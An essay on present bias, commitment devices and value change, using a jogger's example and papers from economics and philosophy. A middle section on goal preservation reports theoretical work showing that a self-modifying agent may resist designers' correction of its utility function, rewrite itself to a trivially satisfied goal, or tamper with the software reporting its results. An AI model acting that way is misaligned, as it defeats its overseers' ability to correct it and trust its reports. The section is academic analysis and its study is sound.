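On Sunday night Ruth plans to run in the morning, but at six on Monday she would rather sleep. Economists have studied such changes of preference when nothing new, such as rain or a bad night, explains them. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) asked what a person should do if she will judge the same options differently once their date arrives. He advised consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan that she will actually carry out. Meacham's alcoholic follows this advice when she stays at home because she expects that she would drink at the bar. But a planner can follow it only if she knows which plans she would carry out, and people often don't know this.

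### A weight on everything later

The standard model of this change of mind is called present bias. An agent adds up costs and benefits, but only what happens now counts in full. She multiplies everything later by a number β between 0 and 1. If u₀ is what she gets now and u₁, u₂ and so on are what she gets later, she values a plan at

u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …)

The full model also includes an ordinary discount factor, δ, which shrinks each later term a little more than the one before. Over a few weeks δ makes almost no difference, so the examples below leave it out. An agent with a β of 1 has no present bias. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) cites three studies of behaviour outside the laboratory that put β between 0.5 and 0.8.

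A second number, β̂, represents the agent's self-model. It is her guess at the β she will have when the time comes. A naive agent has a β̂ of 1, so she expects her later self to share her present preferences. A sophisticated agent has a β̂ equal to β, so she correctly predicts how her preferences will change. A partly naive agent has a β̂ between β and 1. She knows she has a weakness for the present but underestimates it. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin developed these distinctions. Agents of all three kinds can have the same β and differ only in what they believe about it.

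### How many runs to commit to

Suppose Ruth's β is 0.5. Her first run will take 6 units of effort at the time and bring 10 units of benefit later. Each run reduces the effort of the next by 1 unit, to a minimum of 3. For now, suppose she judges each run without considering its effect on later runs.

On Sunday night both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so she halves both. The run is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2, so she plans to go. At six on Monday she counts the effort in full and still halves the benefit, which gives −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, so she stays in bed. On Monday night she will plan to run on Tuesday for the same reason.

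She would get past this point if she could make herself run a few times. The table shows the value of each run on the morning itself, for a β of 0.5 and for a slightly lower β.

| Run | Effort | Value if β = 0.5 | Value if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | −1 | −2 |
| Second | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Third | 4 | +1 | 0 |
| Fourth and later | 3 | +2 | +1 |

If β is 0.5, Ruth needs a commitment that covers two runs. After those, the effort is down to 4, and she keeps running without a further commitment. On Sunday night she would gladly sign up, since the two runs together are worth 0.5 × (4 + 5) = 4.5 to her.

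A naive Ruth would see no need for it. With a β̂ of 1, she expects to value Monday's run at −6 + 10 = +4 when the alarm rings. A partly naive Ruth with a β̂ of 0.7 expects −6 + 7 = +1, so she also leaves herself free. In this example, Ruth correctly predicts what she will do on Monday morning only if her β̂ is below 0.6.

Ruth can therefore plan well without knowing her β exactly. If she thinks it might be 0.5 or 0.4, she can commit to three runs, after which she will continue in either case. If it is 0.5, she would have done the third run anyway, so the extra commitment only removes her freedom to skip that morning. The penalty also has to work for both values. If it comes later, she will give it only the weight β, so with a β of 0.5 it must exceed 2 units to make up the shortfall of 1 on the first morning. With a β of 0.4 it must exceed 5, so a penalty of 6 would be enough in either case.

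Other mistakes are harder to guard against. If each run makes the next easier by only half a unit, three runs are still enough if Ruth's β is 0.5, but she now needs five if it is 0.4. If the effort never falls below 4.5 and her β is 0.4, she will want to stay in bed every morning, and no initial commitment will change that. As with alkjash's gym visits, much depends on how hard running will be once it is a habit.

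### Counting the later runs

The calculation changes if Ruth also counts what today's run does for later ones. Suppose she expects to run every morning from tomorrow whatever she does today. If she skips today, the next three runs will cost her 6, 5 and 4. If she runs today, they will cost 5, 4 and 3. Today's run therefore saves her 3 units of later effort, which she halves, and its value at six on Monday is

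−6 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = +0.5.

She gets up, and she needs no commitment at all. On the second morning the same reckoning gives +1, so she keeps going.

With a β of 0.4, the first run comes to −6 + 4 + 1.2 = −0.8. A naive Ruth then stays in bed, intending to start tomorrow, and can repeat this indefinitely without ever deciding against running. A sophisticated Ruth with the same β might delay the start by a morning, but not forever. If she foresaw endless delay, she would compare running today with never running, and she would choose to run. Today's run on its own is worth −2 to her this morning, but ten easier runs after it would be worth 0.4 × 67 = 26.8.

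So whether Ruth thinks about the habit can decide whether she gets out of bed, and on a cold morning she has a motive not to think about it. Hayashi and Takeoka (2022), in *Habit formation, self-deception, and self-control*, derive a model of this motive from axioms about an agent's choices. Their agent correctly foresees how habits will change her later preferences, but she is tempted to believe that habits won't affect them, and resisting that belief takes self-control. If Ruth gives in to that temptation, Monday's run is back to −1 and she has a reason to stay in bed. Hayashi and Takeoka argue that the model can explain some puzzles about gym attendance and demand for commitments.

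The agent's error resembles the end-of-history illusion, in which people underestimate how much they will change, but this agent has the correct forecast and must make an effort to keep using it. Such a model can show that this behaviour is coherent. Experiments are needed to determine whether people who skip the gym deceive themselves in this way or have simply never noticed that exercise gets easier.

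### Choosing a whole series at once

Ruth could also treat Monday's run as one of a series. Suppose, leaving habit aside, that every run takes 6 units of effort. At six in the morning, today's run is worth −1 to her, but tomorrow's is worth +2 because both its effort and its benefit are still to come. If she had to run on both days or neither, the two runs together would be worth +1, and she would get up. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, argues that people resist temptation largely by bundling their choices like this. For example, someone might ask whether to be a person who drinks before noon, rather than whether to have this drink.

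*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes an experiment on bundling by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello. For each participant, the experimenters found two sums of money such that she preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum in sixteen days to the smaller one in ten. They told participants that the same choice would come up five times, ten days apart, and that they could choose differently each time. This alone led 33 per cent to switch to waiting for the larger sum. When the experimenters added that a person's present choice was the best indication of her later ones, 46 per cent switched, though the sample was too small to distinguish this from 33. When participants had to make a single choice for the whole series, 84 per cent chose to wait.

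Most people waited when the choices really were tied together, but a minority did when they had to tie the choices together themselves. The second is harder because nothing forces Ruth to choose between running on both days and running on neither. She can stay in bed today and run tomorrow, and at six on Monday that is the plan she likes best. Ainslie answers that she doesn't know what she will do tomorrow, and what she does today is among her best evidence. If she stays in bed, she will have less reason to believe that she will run tomorrow.

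### Lapses as evidence

Bénabou and Tirole turn this answer into a model of personal rules, meaning promises to oneself that nobody else enforces. They find Ainslie vague about why a lapse today should make another more likely. In their model, a lapse has this effect because people don't know how strong their will is and can't later recall how tempted they felt, so they draw conclusions about themselves from what they remember doing.

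An example with invented numbers shows how such a rule can hold. On each of two mornings, Ruth first decides whether to get up. If she stays in bed she gets 9, though at 6 a.m. the warmth makes it seem worth 12. If she goes out, her legs begin to hurt halfway round, and she can finish or walk home. Finishing gives her −6 at that moment and 22 later, while walking home gives her 0 at that moment and 11 later. Her β at the halfway point is either 0.5 (a weak will) or 0.75 (a strong will). She finds out which only when her legs hurt, and by the next morning she can't recall the feeling.

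On the second morning she has no later run to protect. If her will is weak, finishing is worth −6 + 0.5 × 22 = 5 and walking home is worth 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, so she walks home. If it is strong, finishing wins by 10.5 to 8.25. When the alarm rings, she therefore expects a net 16 from going out if she is strong and 11 if she is weak. Let ρ be the probability she gives to being strong. She gets up if

16ρ + 11(1 − ρ) > 12,

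which means that ρ must be above 0.2.

If her will is in fact weak but she started with a ρ of 0.5, then halfway round on the first morning she would like to walk home, by a margin of half a unit. But if she does, she will remember it tomorrow, conclude that she is weak, and stay in bed, getting 9 instead of 11. She gives that loss of 2 half its weight, so it counts as 1. That is more than the half unit she would gain by stopping, so she finishes the run.

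The rule works only because Ruth doesn't know her β and can't later recall how close she came to stopping. If she knew from the start that her β was 0.5, she would learn nothing new from a lapse, so the fear of one would not motivate her. She would stay in bed on both mornings and get 18 in all, instead of the 27 she gets in the example (16 on the first morning and 11 on the second). The rule would also fail if she could recall how close she came to stopping, because then finishing would not protect her good opinion of herself. She does have to remember the lapse itself, however. With these numbers, the rule fails if she would forget a lapse more than half the time.

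So a gap in an agent's self-model can improve its conduct, but the helpful gap is uncertainty, and the agent in the model reasons correctly about what it doesn't know. If Ruth felt certain she was strong, she would not fear a lapse, because she would explain it away.

Low confidence makes the rule weaker. Suppose Ruth starts with a ρ of 0.1. If a weak Ruth always finished, finishing would be no evidence either way, ρ would stay at 0.1, and she wouldn't get up the next day. In equilibrium, a weak Ruth who will certainly remember a lapse finishes four times in nine, which is rare enough that a finished run raises ρ to 0.2. At that level she is just willing to try again, and does so half the time.

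If a friend drags Ruth round the course on the first morning, she learns nothing about her will from the run. Her confidence stays at 0.1, and she doesn't get up on the second morning. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that outside control helps people with very low confidence, harms those in the middle, and makes no difference to the confident. They apply this to strict parents, whose children behave well at home but may later lack the confidence to control themselves.

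The committed runs in the earlier example have the opposite effect, because they make later runs easier. Ruth can't tell from theory which effect will be larger in her case. Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, found that paying people to attend a gym for a month raised their attendance afterwards, and that the increase came entirely from people who had not gone regularly before. Any damage to people's self-trust there was evidently smaller than the benefit. Someone who is paid to go is also still free to stay at home, so she can take some credit for going.

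### Rules that are too strict

Personal rules need exceptions, and a person who judges herself by her record has to decide which exceptions are legitimate. Suppose Ruth's will is strong and her knee starts to hurt, so that the effort and pain of finishing now count as −12. By her own reckoning in January, finishing would be worth 22 − 12 = 10 and walking home 11, so she ought to walk home. But if she will later take any lapse as proof of weakness, walking home would also lose her tomorrow's run, which is worth 7 more to her than a morning in bed. At the halfway point, finishing is worth −12 + 0.75 × 22 = 4.5 and walking home is worth 8.25 − 0.75 × 7 = 3, so she runs on with an injured knee to avoid seeing herself as weak.

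Bénabou and Tirole call such rules compulsive and use them to explain misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. In the model, these people have the ordinary bias towards the present but worry about it so much that they treat every decision as a test. To an onlooker, they therefore seem to care too much about the future.

A more forgiving rule would let Ruth walk home when her knee hurts and run the next day. That works only if she can tell afterwards whether the knee really hurt. If she is good at inventing excuses and knows it, she can't trust the ones she remembers. According to the model, unreliable excuses make a weak-willed person give in more often, since she can always blame her knee, while a strong-willed person becomes more rigid, since she can no longer point to her knee to prove she didn't just give in.

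To help with this, Ruth might write in a diary each evening whether she finished and whether the knee was swollen. But nobody makes her keep the diary honestly, and after a lapse she has good reason to leave the page blank. Bénabou and Tirole show that people can keep up an honest record if lying takes more effort than telling the truth. Those who have kept to their rule then record it, so a blank page is taken as a sign of a lapse. They add that a person may do better to treat one part of her life as hopeless than to let failures there lower her confidence everywhere else.

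Much of the evidence for this theory is indirect. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had tested whether personal rules work through a person's reputation with herself, but they cite Kirby and Guastello's experiment in support of a closely related idea. They also cite an experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, who asked people to hold a hand in very cold water. People who believed that tolerating the cold was a sign of a healthy heart kept their hand in longer than before, while those who believed it was a sign of a bad heart took it out sooner. This couldn't have changed their hearts, so they seem to have been giving themselves good news. Someone might finish a run for a similar reason, in order to be a person who finishes.

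### What gym members pay

Uncertainty about one's β can be useful, but confidently overestimating it is expensive. DellaVigna and Malmendier studied about three years of contract and daily attendance records for 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. At two of the clubs, people could pay $100 for a ten-visit pass or a flat monthly fee, usually more than $70, for unlimited visits. Monthly members without an employer subsidy paid an average of $17.27 per visit in their first six months, and four in five would have paid less for the same visits with passes. Over a whole membership, the average loss was about $600 out of $1,400.

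Naivety is one explanation, since a member who expects to come nine or ten times a month is right to choose the flat fee. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 gym users how often they expected to go in the next month, and the average answer was 9.5 visits. Average attendance at the clubs was 4.17. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the 48 people were shoppers at a mall in California and the attendance records came from the other side of the country. Most of the shoppers seemed to understand the prices well enough, because 30 of the 48 preferred the ten-visit pass when asked to imagine that they expected only five visits a month.

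But a sophisticated person might also choose the flat fee. Each visit then costs her nothing extra, and she may be willing to overpay for that encouragement. To separate the two explanations, DellaVigna and Malmendier looked at when members cancelled. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled, which she could do in person or by letter. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of her contract, and she paid $187 for those months. The gap was at least four months for one member in five.

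A small calculation shows why this points to naivety. Suppose cancelling takes $10 worth of trouble and saves $1 a day, and β is 0.7. A naive member expects that if she waits, she will cancel tomorrow. That would cost her 0.7 × (10 + 1) = $7.70, less than the $10 of cancelling now, so she waits, and tomorrow she reasons the same way. A sophisticated member correctly predicts how long she would delay. A delay of d days costs her 0.7 × (10 + d), which exceeds $10 once d reaches 5, so she cancels today if she would otherwise take five days or longer.

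DellaVigna and Malmendier ran a more realistic version, in which the trouble of cancelling varies from day to day and even a naive member eventually finds an easy day. Sophisticated members took less than 15 days on average to cancel, even with a β as low as 0.5. Naive members with a β of 0.7 took about as long as real members. This match depends on assuming that the trouble doesn't vary much. If it varied a lot, naive members would soon find an easy day too, and the model would no longer fit the data.

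Two other findings suggest that putting off paperwork doesn't fully explain the pattern. People on the monthly contract were 17 per cent more likely to be members after a year than people who had bought a full year in advance, although they had paid extra for the freedom to leave. The annual contract expired without anyone having to cancel it. Members who paid the most per visit also tended to take the longest to cancel, as one would expect if the same overconfidence caused both.

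We can't tell from the records exactly what the members were wrong about. Someone who overestimates her future self-control will behave much like someone who overestimates her future efficiency, and DellaVigna and Malmendier accept either explanation. They also think pressure from sales staff may account for some of the results. Whichever explanation is right, Ruth should be suspicious of any plan that relies on her doing something tedious later, whenever she chooses, including the plan to cancel her commitment once the habit has formed.

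### Why experience may not correct the mistake

After a year of paying for visits she didn't make, a gym member has plenty of evidence about herself to learn from. But in *Learning Self-Control* (2011), the economist Nageeb Ali showed that an agent who learns about her temptations by rational inference can stop learning before she knows the truth. This agent chooses how much to commit herself based on what she believes so far. If she commits herself fully, she never faces the temptation and so never finds out whether she could have resisted it.

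Ruth would be in this position if she believed that her β was 0.4 and paid her friend to fetch her every morning. Even if her β were really 0.7, she would not learn this from experience. A person who is too optimistic does not commit herself in advance, so she fails and has the chance to notice her mistake. Too much pessimism can last indefinitely because it leads a person to avoid the situations that would disprove it. Ali also found conditions under which learning does become complete, and applied them to a person deciding how much to save.

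Ali's agent is willing to believe whatever the evidence supports. The agent in *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) is convinced that her motives are better than they are, and she never revises that view. She remembers what she did but not her reasons at the time, so when her behaviour disappoints her she has to find some other explanation. A smoker who smokes more than he meant to may decide that cigarettes help him concentrate. In the 2024 version of the paper, a person who exercises less than she expected concludes that exercise is less beneficial or more burdensome than she had thought.

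Suppose Ruth chooses how many minutes to run. Running m minutes takes m²/2 units of effort now, and each minute brings some benefit later, so her best choice in minutes is β times the benefit per minute. The true benefit per minute averages 60. Each morning she estimates it as the midpoint between how much good she feels a run would do her that day and her settled belief about how much good running does her in general. The daily feeling also averages 60. Her β is 0.5, but she is sure it is 0.75.

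At first her settled belief about the benefit of running is correct, at 60. She expects to run 0.75 × 60 = 45 minutes on an average day, but she runs 0.5 × 60 = 30. She won't revise her estimate of β, and she has forgotten how each morning felt, so she infers that running is less beneficial than she believed. She then runs even less and lowers her estimate again, until she believes the benefit is 30. On an average morning she now takes the midpoint of 60 and 30, which is 45, and runs 0.5 × 45 = 22.5 minutes. This matches her prediction of 0.75 × 30 = 22.5.

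At that point, Ruth's diary matches her forecast, so she has no reason to doubt her self-model. A sophisticated Ruth with the same β would be running 30 minutes. Heidhues and colleagues call Ruth's situation "apparent sophistication" and point out that it undermines a common test. Economists usually count people as sophisticated if they correctly predict their own behaviour, and Ruth would pass this test without being sophisticated.

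Her mistake reappears when her incentives change. If her employer offers a reward worth 20 per minute, to be paid later, she expects to run 0.75 × 20 = 15 minutes more but actually runs 0.5 × 20 = 10 minutes more. Heidhues and colleagues see the same pattern in a 2022 study of payday loans by Hunt Allcott and co-authors. Experienced borrowers predicted fairly well how much they would borrow, but they misjudged how they would respond to a new incentive not to borrow. Heidhues and colleagues add that nobody has tested directly for apparent sophistication.

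This result matters for anyone who tries to change gradually, because a person who wants new habits is trying to change the conditions under which her forecasts have been accurate. A good record of predicting her current behavior doesn't show that she can predict how she will respond to a commitment or a new routine. She could find out by trying a small change first and comparing what happens with what she expected.

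Heidhues and colleagues prove that a flattering self-model makes an agent's behaviour worse by her own preferred standard when she is choosing how much of something to do. If she is deciding when to do it, the mistake can sometimes help. Someone who keeps putting off work may infer that she is usually very busy. An ordinary day then seems unusually free to her, and she gets on with the work. In one version of the model, she ends up behaving exactly as a person without present bias would, but small changes to the set-up make her do too much too early.

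Other people may see the bias more clearly. Heidhues and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Anastassia Fedyk in which the average participant understood other participants' present bias almost perfectly but was completely naive about her own. If that holds outside the laboratory, Ruth could ask her friend how many runs the commitment should cover.

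## By whose values should a change of values be judged?

Ruth wants to be fit, and so far she has judged all her plans, from alarms to bets to habits, by whether they help. But a year of running may change what she wants as well as what she does. She could come to care more about her race times than about her knees. If she foresaw this in January, would she have a reason to prevent it?

### The case for guarding a goal

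Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that any sufficiently intelligent system would have a reason to keep its later versions pursuing its current goal, because the goal is then more likely to be achieved. Omohundro's "drives" are tendencies that a machine can have without feeling any urge, as *Instrumental succession* explains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated them as the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that a few means, such as staying in existence and keeping one's desires, help with a wide range of ends.

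Gandhi refuses the murder pill for this reason, and *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* concludes more generally that an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never knowingly alter it. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow considers an agent whose desires are picked at random and finds that instrumental rationality still biases it towards preserving them. This is a much weaker claim than that the agent will never knowingly change them.

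An agent with several goals may also have less reason to guard each of them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues, in the case of self-preservation, that a means that serves one of an agent's goals need not serve the whole set. If Ruth kept her fondness for late nights, she would satisfy it more, but her health would suffer, so on balance she would be glad to lose it.

### Scoring a future in which one has changed

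Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other sets the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step, which can stay the same. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1. The agent adds these up, weighting the utility k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

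To compare its options, such an agent has to put a value on futures in which it has changed. It can do this in three ways:

- A hedonistic agent scores each later step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores later steps with its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its acts.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it expects each later act to come from the policy it will have by then.

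Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the program type a command that sets its own utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose it has ten games left, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and discounting is small enough to ignore. It will win eight games if it keeps its original utility function. If it types the command, every result will have utility 1, so it will have no reason to prefer one move to another and will lose all ten.

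| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the easier goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic program gives ten lost games the maximum score because its new utility function will do so. No policy can do better, since this one reaches the highest total possible in the model, 1/(1 − γ). The ignorant program still values winning, but it expects to keep playing well after the command, so it rates both options equally and may type the command by accident. The realistic program predicts that it would play badly and lose, as judged by its current utility function.

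The main theorem applies to realistic agents that meet two conditions. The agent's utility function and its beliefs about what it will observe must not depend on whether it has modified itself, and its first policy must be the best one by the realistic way of scoring. Each act the agent takes is then worth as much by its original utility function as the act its first policy would have chosen, whatever the agent observes and however often it rewrites itself.

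The proof works one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers installing a policy that would act worse than its first policy after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so the new policy has a lower expected value, and an agent that always takes the best act won't install it. Any policy it does install is therefore as good as the first, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as a rewrite that lets it compute faster. Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one best policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers all the best policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

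Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well, since the theorem measures their performance by the standard they use themselves. That standard may also be bad. An agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct the function. An agent whose utility function was meant to change as it learned will prefer to turn itself into one that no longer learns. The chess program might also keep its goal but tamper with the software that reports the results.

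The most demanding assumption about an agent like Ruth is that she knows what each modification will do. People who expect their present tastes to last, as most did in Quoidbach's studies, are closer to the ignorant agent. They care about the right things but don't foresee that their tastes will have changed by the time they make the choices.

### What happens when the agent makes mistakes

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept this model but made the agent imperfect in four ways. It might choose acts slightly worse than the best, have a utility function slightly different from the one its designers intended, hold somewhat wrong beliefs about the world, or use the wrong discount factor. For each imperfection, they calculated how much value the agent could lose in the worst case, counting from step t onwards.

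Only the first imperfection lets the loss grow over time. If ε is the largest mistake the agent will tolerate in a single choice, the loss can reach

ε / γ^(t−1),

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the agent's whole future is worth at most 10. The possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, 0.29 at the eleventh and 2.4 at the thirty-first. By the forty-fifth it is the full 10.

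The growth comes from discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 2.4 thirty steps ahead counts for only 2.4 × 0.9³⁰, or about 0.1, so an agent that tolerates mistakes of that size may accept a self-modification that causes the loss. It then loses the full 2.4 when that step arrives. Heavier discounting makes the deterioration faster. By contrast, an agent that chooses perfectly but has the wrong beliefs or values never accepts a change that looks worse to it, however small or distant the harm. Its successors keep pursuing the same slightly wrong thing, so self-modification does not make the original error worse.

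A constant loss can still be large. With the same figures, an agent can lose 2 of the possible 10 from the start through an error of 0.1 in its utility function, and about 9.5 through an error of 0.1 in its beliefs. For a short project, wrong beliefs may be the greater danger.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will do so badly. They also assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody can correct it from outside. Neither assumption is true of Ruth. But she does make slightly bad choices, and in their model any agent that makes such choices can deteriorate. Suppose she joins a club whose members train through injuries. In January, she enjoys the company and gives little weight to the prospect that she will care less about her knees in three years.

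### Does rationality forbid dropping a goal?

A realistic agent judges the future by its present values. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires it to keep those values. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality.

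Southan and his co-authors give the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake, and she declines. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, so she did not fail at her goal then. By Tuesday she no longer has the goal, so it gives her no reason to accept. She never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time. Southan and his co-authors agree that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but they deny that an agent is irrational if it gives the goal up.

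Southan posted *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on the internet forum LessWrong, where a critic adapted another of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and keeping the goal is a necessary means to that end.

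The paper anticipates this objection and replies that an agent that abandons a goal can't fail to achieve it while still having it, because the failure always comes later, when the goal is no longer its own. The critic answers that an agent is means-irrational when it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, whether or not it still has the goal when the failure comes. If Marian didn't buy paint on the day the shop was open, she would be irrational on that day, even though the wall would stay white until much later.

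The critic seems to be right about Marian, but Southan and his co-authors may be right about Ronya. Parfit distinguished desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that are not. Most people want cake tomorrow only if they will still feel like it, so Ronya loses nothing by ceasing to want it. But if Marian wants the wall to be blue whether or not she keeps caring about it, she has a reason now to press the button. Ruth's wish for a healthy heart is like Marian's, while her wish to beat her neighbour's time may be like Ronya's.

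Another reader compared two ways of adding up future utility, roughly those of the realistic and the hedonistic agent, and knew of no satisfactory formula for an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals. Southan replied that his argument doesn't concern any particular utility function, and that dropping a goal need not satisfy anything. He accepted that machines built to resemble people might protect their goals for other reasons, but disputed the claim that any rational agent, however alien, must protect its goals.

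### Choosing a life one can't imagine

Some agents hope that their values will change. Kate and the stranded driver wanted new dispositions that would serve the values they already had, but a man who finds children tedious may hope that fatherhood will change what he cares about. A realistic agent with his present values would treat that change as damage.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't make such choices in the usual way. She imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. Her friends have all done it, and they say they love it but that nobody can understand it beforehand. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and she couldn't have learned this any other way. Tasting a durian for the first time is a minor example. An experience is personally transformative if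 it changes what a person most deeply cares about. Becoming a vampire would be both, and Paul thinks having a first child often is too.

Suppose Ruth is wondering whether to have a child. To compare expected utilities, she has to put a number on life as a parent. Paul argues that she can't do this if the number is supposed to reflect what that life would be like for her.

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, replied that Ruth can be uncertain about her own utilities just as she is uncertain about the weather. Say she gives life without a child a 6. If she thinks life as a parent has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 9 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth 2, its expected utility is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, and she should have the child.

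Ruth would have to base those figures on what other parents report. Paul objects that their experience may not match hers, and that if she trusts statistics over her own view of her future, she is no longer choosing from her own perspective. The first objection is a fair warning about the evidence. The second is less convincing, because other people may predict Ruth's future more accurately than she can, and she can choose for herself to rely on their predictions.

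But the 9 is the score Ruth would give as a parent, after the child had changed what she cares about. As she is now, she might give the same life, with its broken nights and missed runs, a 4. The chess program's top marks for ten lost games also came from the values it would have after the change.

Paul suggests that Ruth ask whether she wants to discover what she would become. An agent with very poor foresight can answer this, since it doesn't require a forecast. But Ruth could be equally curious about parenthood and life in a convent, and then her curiosity wouldn't help her choose between them. Paul allows that people can rule out some experiences, such as being eaten by a shark, without trying them. Paul's advice is least helpful when several unfamiliar lives are open to someone and none is obviously terrible.

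### Giving each self some weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew turns to the problem of whose score to use. He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like the members of a group that has to make one choice for everybody. Each self has its own utility function, and the person should rank her options by a weighted average:

U = a × (past utility) + b × (present utility) + c × (future utility),

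where the weights a, b and c add up to 1.

One of his examples is Aneri, who is choosing whether to train as a police officer or a conservation officer. She knows that people's values tend to adapt to their work. Suppose her selves would rate the two careers as follows, where the last column shows each career's rating by the person it would turn her into.

| | Past Aneri | Present Aneri | Future Aneri |
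|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Conservation | 9 | 6 | 7 |

If her past self gets a weight of 0.2 and her present and future selves get 0.4 each, the police career scores 0.6 + 2 + 3.6 = 6.2 and conservation scores 1.8 + 2.4 + 2.8 = 7, so she should choose conservation. If she ignores her past self and gives her present self 0.3 and her future self 0.7, the police career scores 7.8 and conservation scores 6.7, so she should join the police.

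So the weights can decide the matter, and Pettigrew doesn't derive a single correct set. He thinks past selves can have some claim, for instance because a later self benefits from their sacrifices. He also has to assume that a 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from another. Economists face the same difficulty when they compare different people's satisfaction, and it isn't much easier to solve within one life.

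Aneri judges like a realistic agent if her present self has all the weight, but comes close to the hedonistic agent, and faces the same temptation, if her future self has all of it. Suppose a drug would make her give 10 to whatever job she had. Under the first set of weights, the drug raises conservation's score from 7 to 8.2, provided that her other selves don't mind it. If the past and present Aneri each mark the drugged life down by 2 points, they cancel the gain exactly, and if they mark it down further, she should refuse the drug. Pettigrew's method allows an agent to make itself easy to please, but counts the objections of its other selves against doing so.

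The method can still be useful when part of the table is blank. Suppose Aneri has no idea what police work would do to her. Under the first set of weights, even a future self who rated the police career 10 would raise its score only to 6.6, and conservation would still win with 7, so she can leave that entry empty. Under the second set, she should join the police only if that unknown self would rate the career above about 7.4, so the choice depends on a guess. An agent that predicts its later values poorly therefore has a practical reason to look for options that win over a wide range of guesses, as Ruth did when she chose three committed runs because they would work for either value of her β.

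This helps only with ignorance Aneri knows she has. If she assumes that conservation work will leave her values as they are, she will fill in that column with false confidence, and the weighted average will look just as precise.

### Working towards a value one doesn't yet have

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people seldom acquire values through a single choice. Someone who becomes a parent may have spent years looking after friends' children and imagining a family, and goes on learning to value parenthood long after the birth. Callard calls this aspiration, the effort to come to care about something whose value one doesn't yet fully grasp.

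Callard discusses a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music. The symphonies bore her at first, and she may have to promise herself a treat for staying awake. She will think she has failed if she gets only the grade and the treats, whereas a classmate who came for an easy grade will be content with the grade.

It is hard to see what justifies a person's efforts to learn to love music. If her present values support the effort, say because she wants to be cultivated, that love seems to be only a means to something she already values, not a new value. If they don't support it, she has, by her own standards, no reason to begin.

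Callard answers that aspirants act on "proleptic" reasons, which anticipate a value they can't yet appreciate properly. Such a reason combines something that moves the student now, such as the treat or her admiration for her teacher, with the value of music itself, of which she has only a vague idea. She knows that her present reason is inadequate and expects to replace it with a better one. Her earlier efforts make sense by the standard of her later self, who does appreciate music, although the earlier self brings the later one about.

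Ruth might come to love running in this way. She runs for her health, but a neighbour clearly loves running for its own sake, and Ruth suspects that she is missing something. When a long run bores her, she takes the boredom as a sign that she hasn't yet learned what to notice. A realistic agent would see no point in learning to love running unless it also made her fitter.

The account suits an agent that can't foresee its later values, because Ruth needs only a rough idea of what she is after, and she can refine it as she goes. She can also stop, since trying to love running for a month commits her to much less than having a child would. Each month also gives her a little evidence about whether her neighbour was right.

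Callard's account doesn't tell an aspirant which values to aspire to, and she will find it hard to notice if she has chosen bad ones. A recruit to a cult also vaguely senses that something is valuable, admires people who seem to grasp it, and treats his own doubts as a failure to understand. His later self will approve of the change, but Gandhi's would too after taking the pill, so later approval doesn't show that a change was good. Callard can reply that the pill bypasses a person's understanding, while an aspirant gradually acquires it. This distinguishes the aspirant from Gandhi more clearly than from the recruit, who may also have worked at his new values for years.

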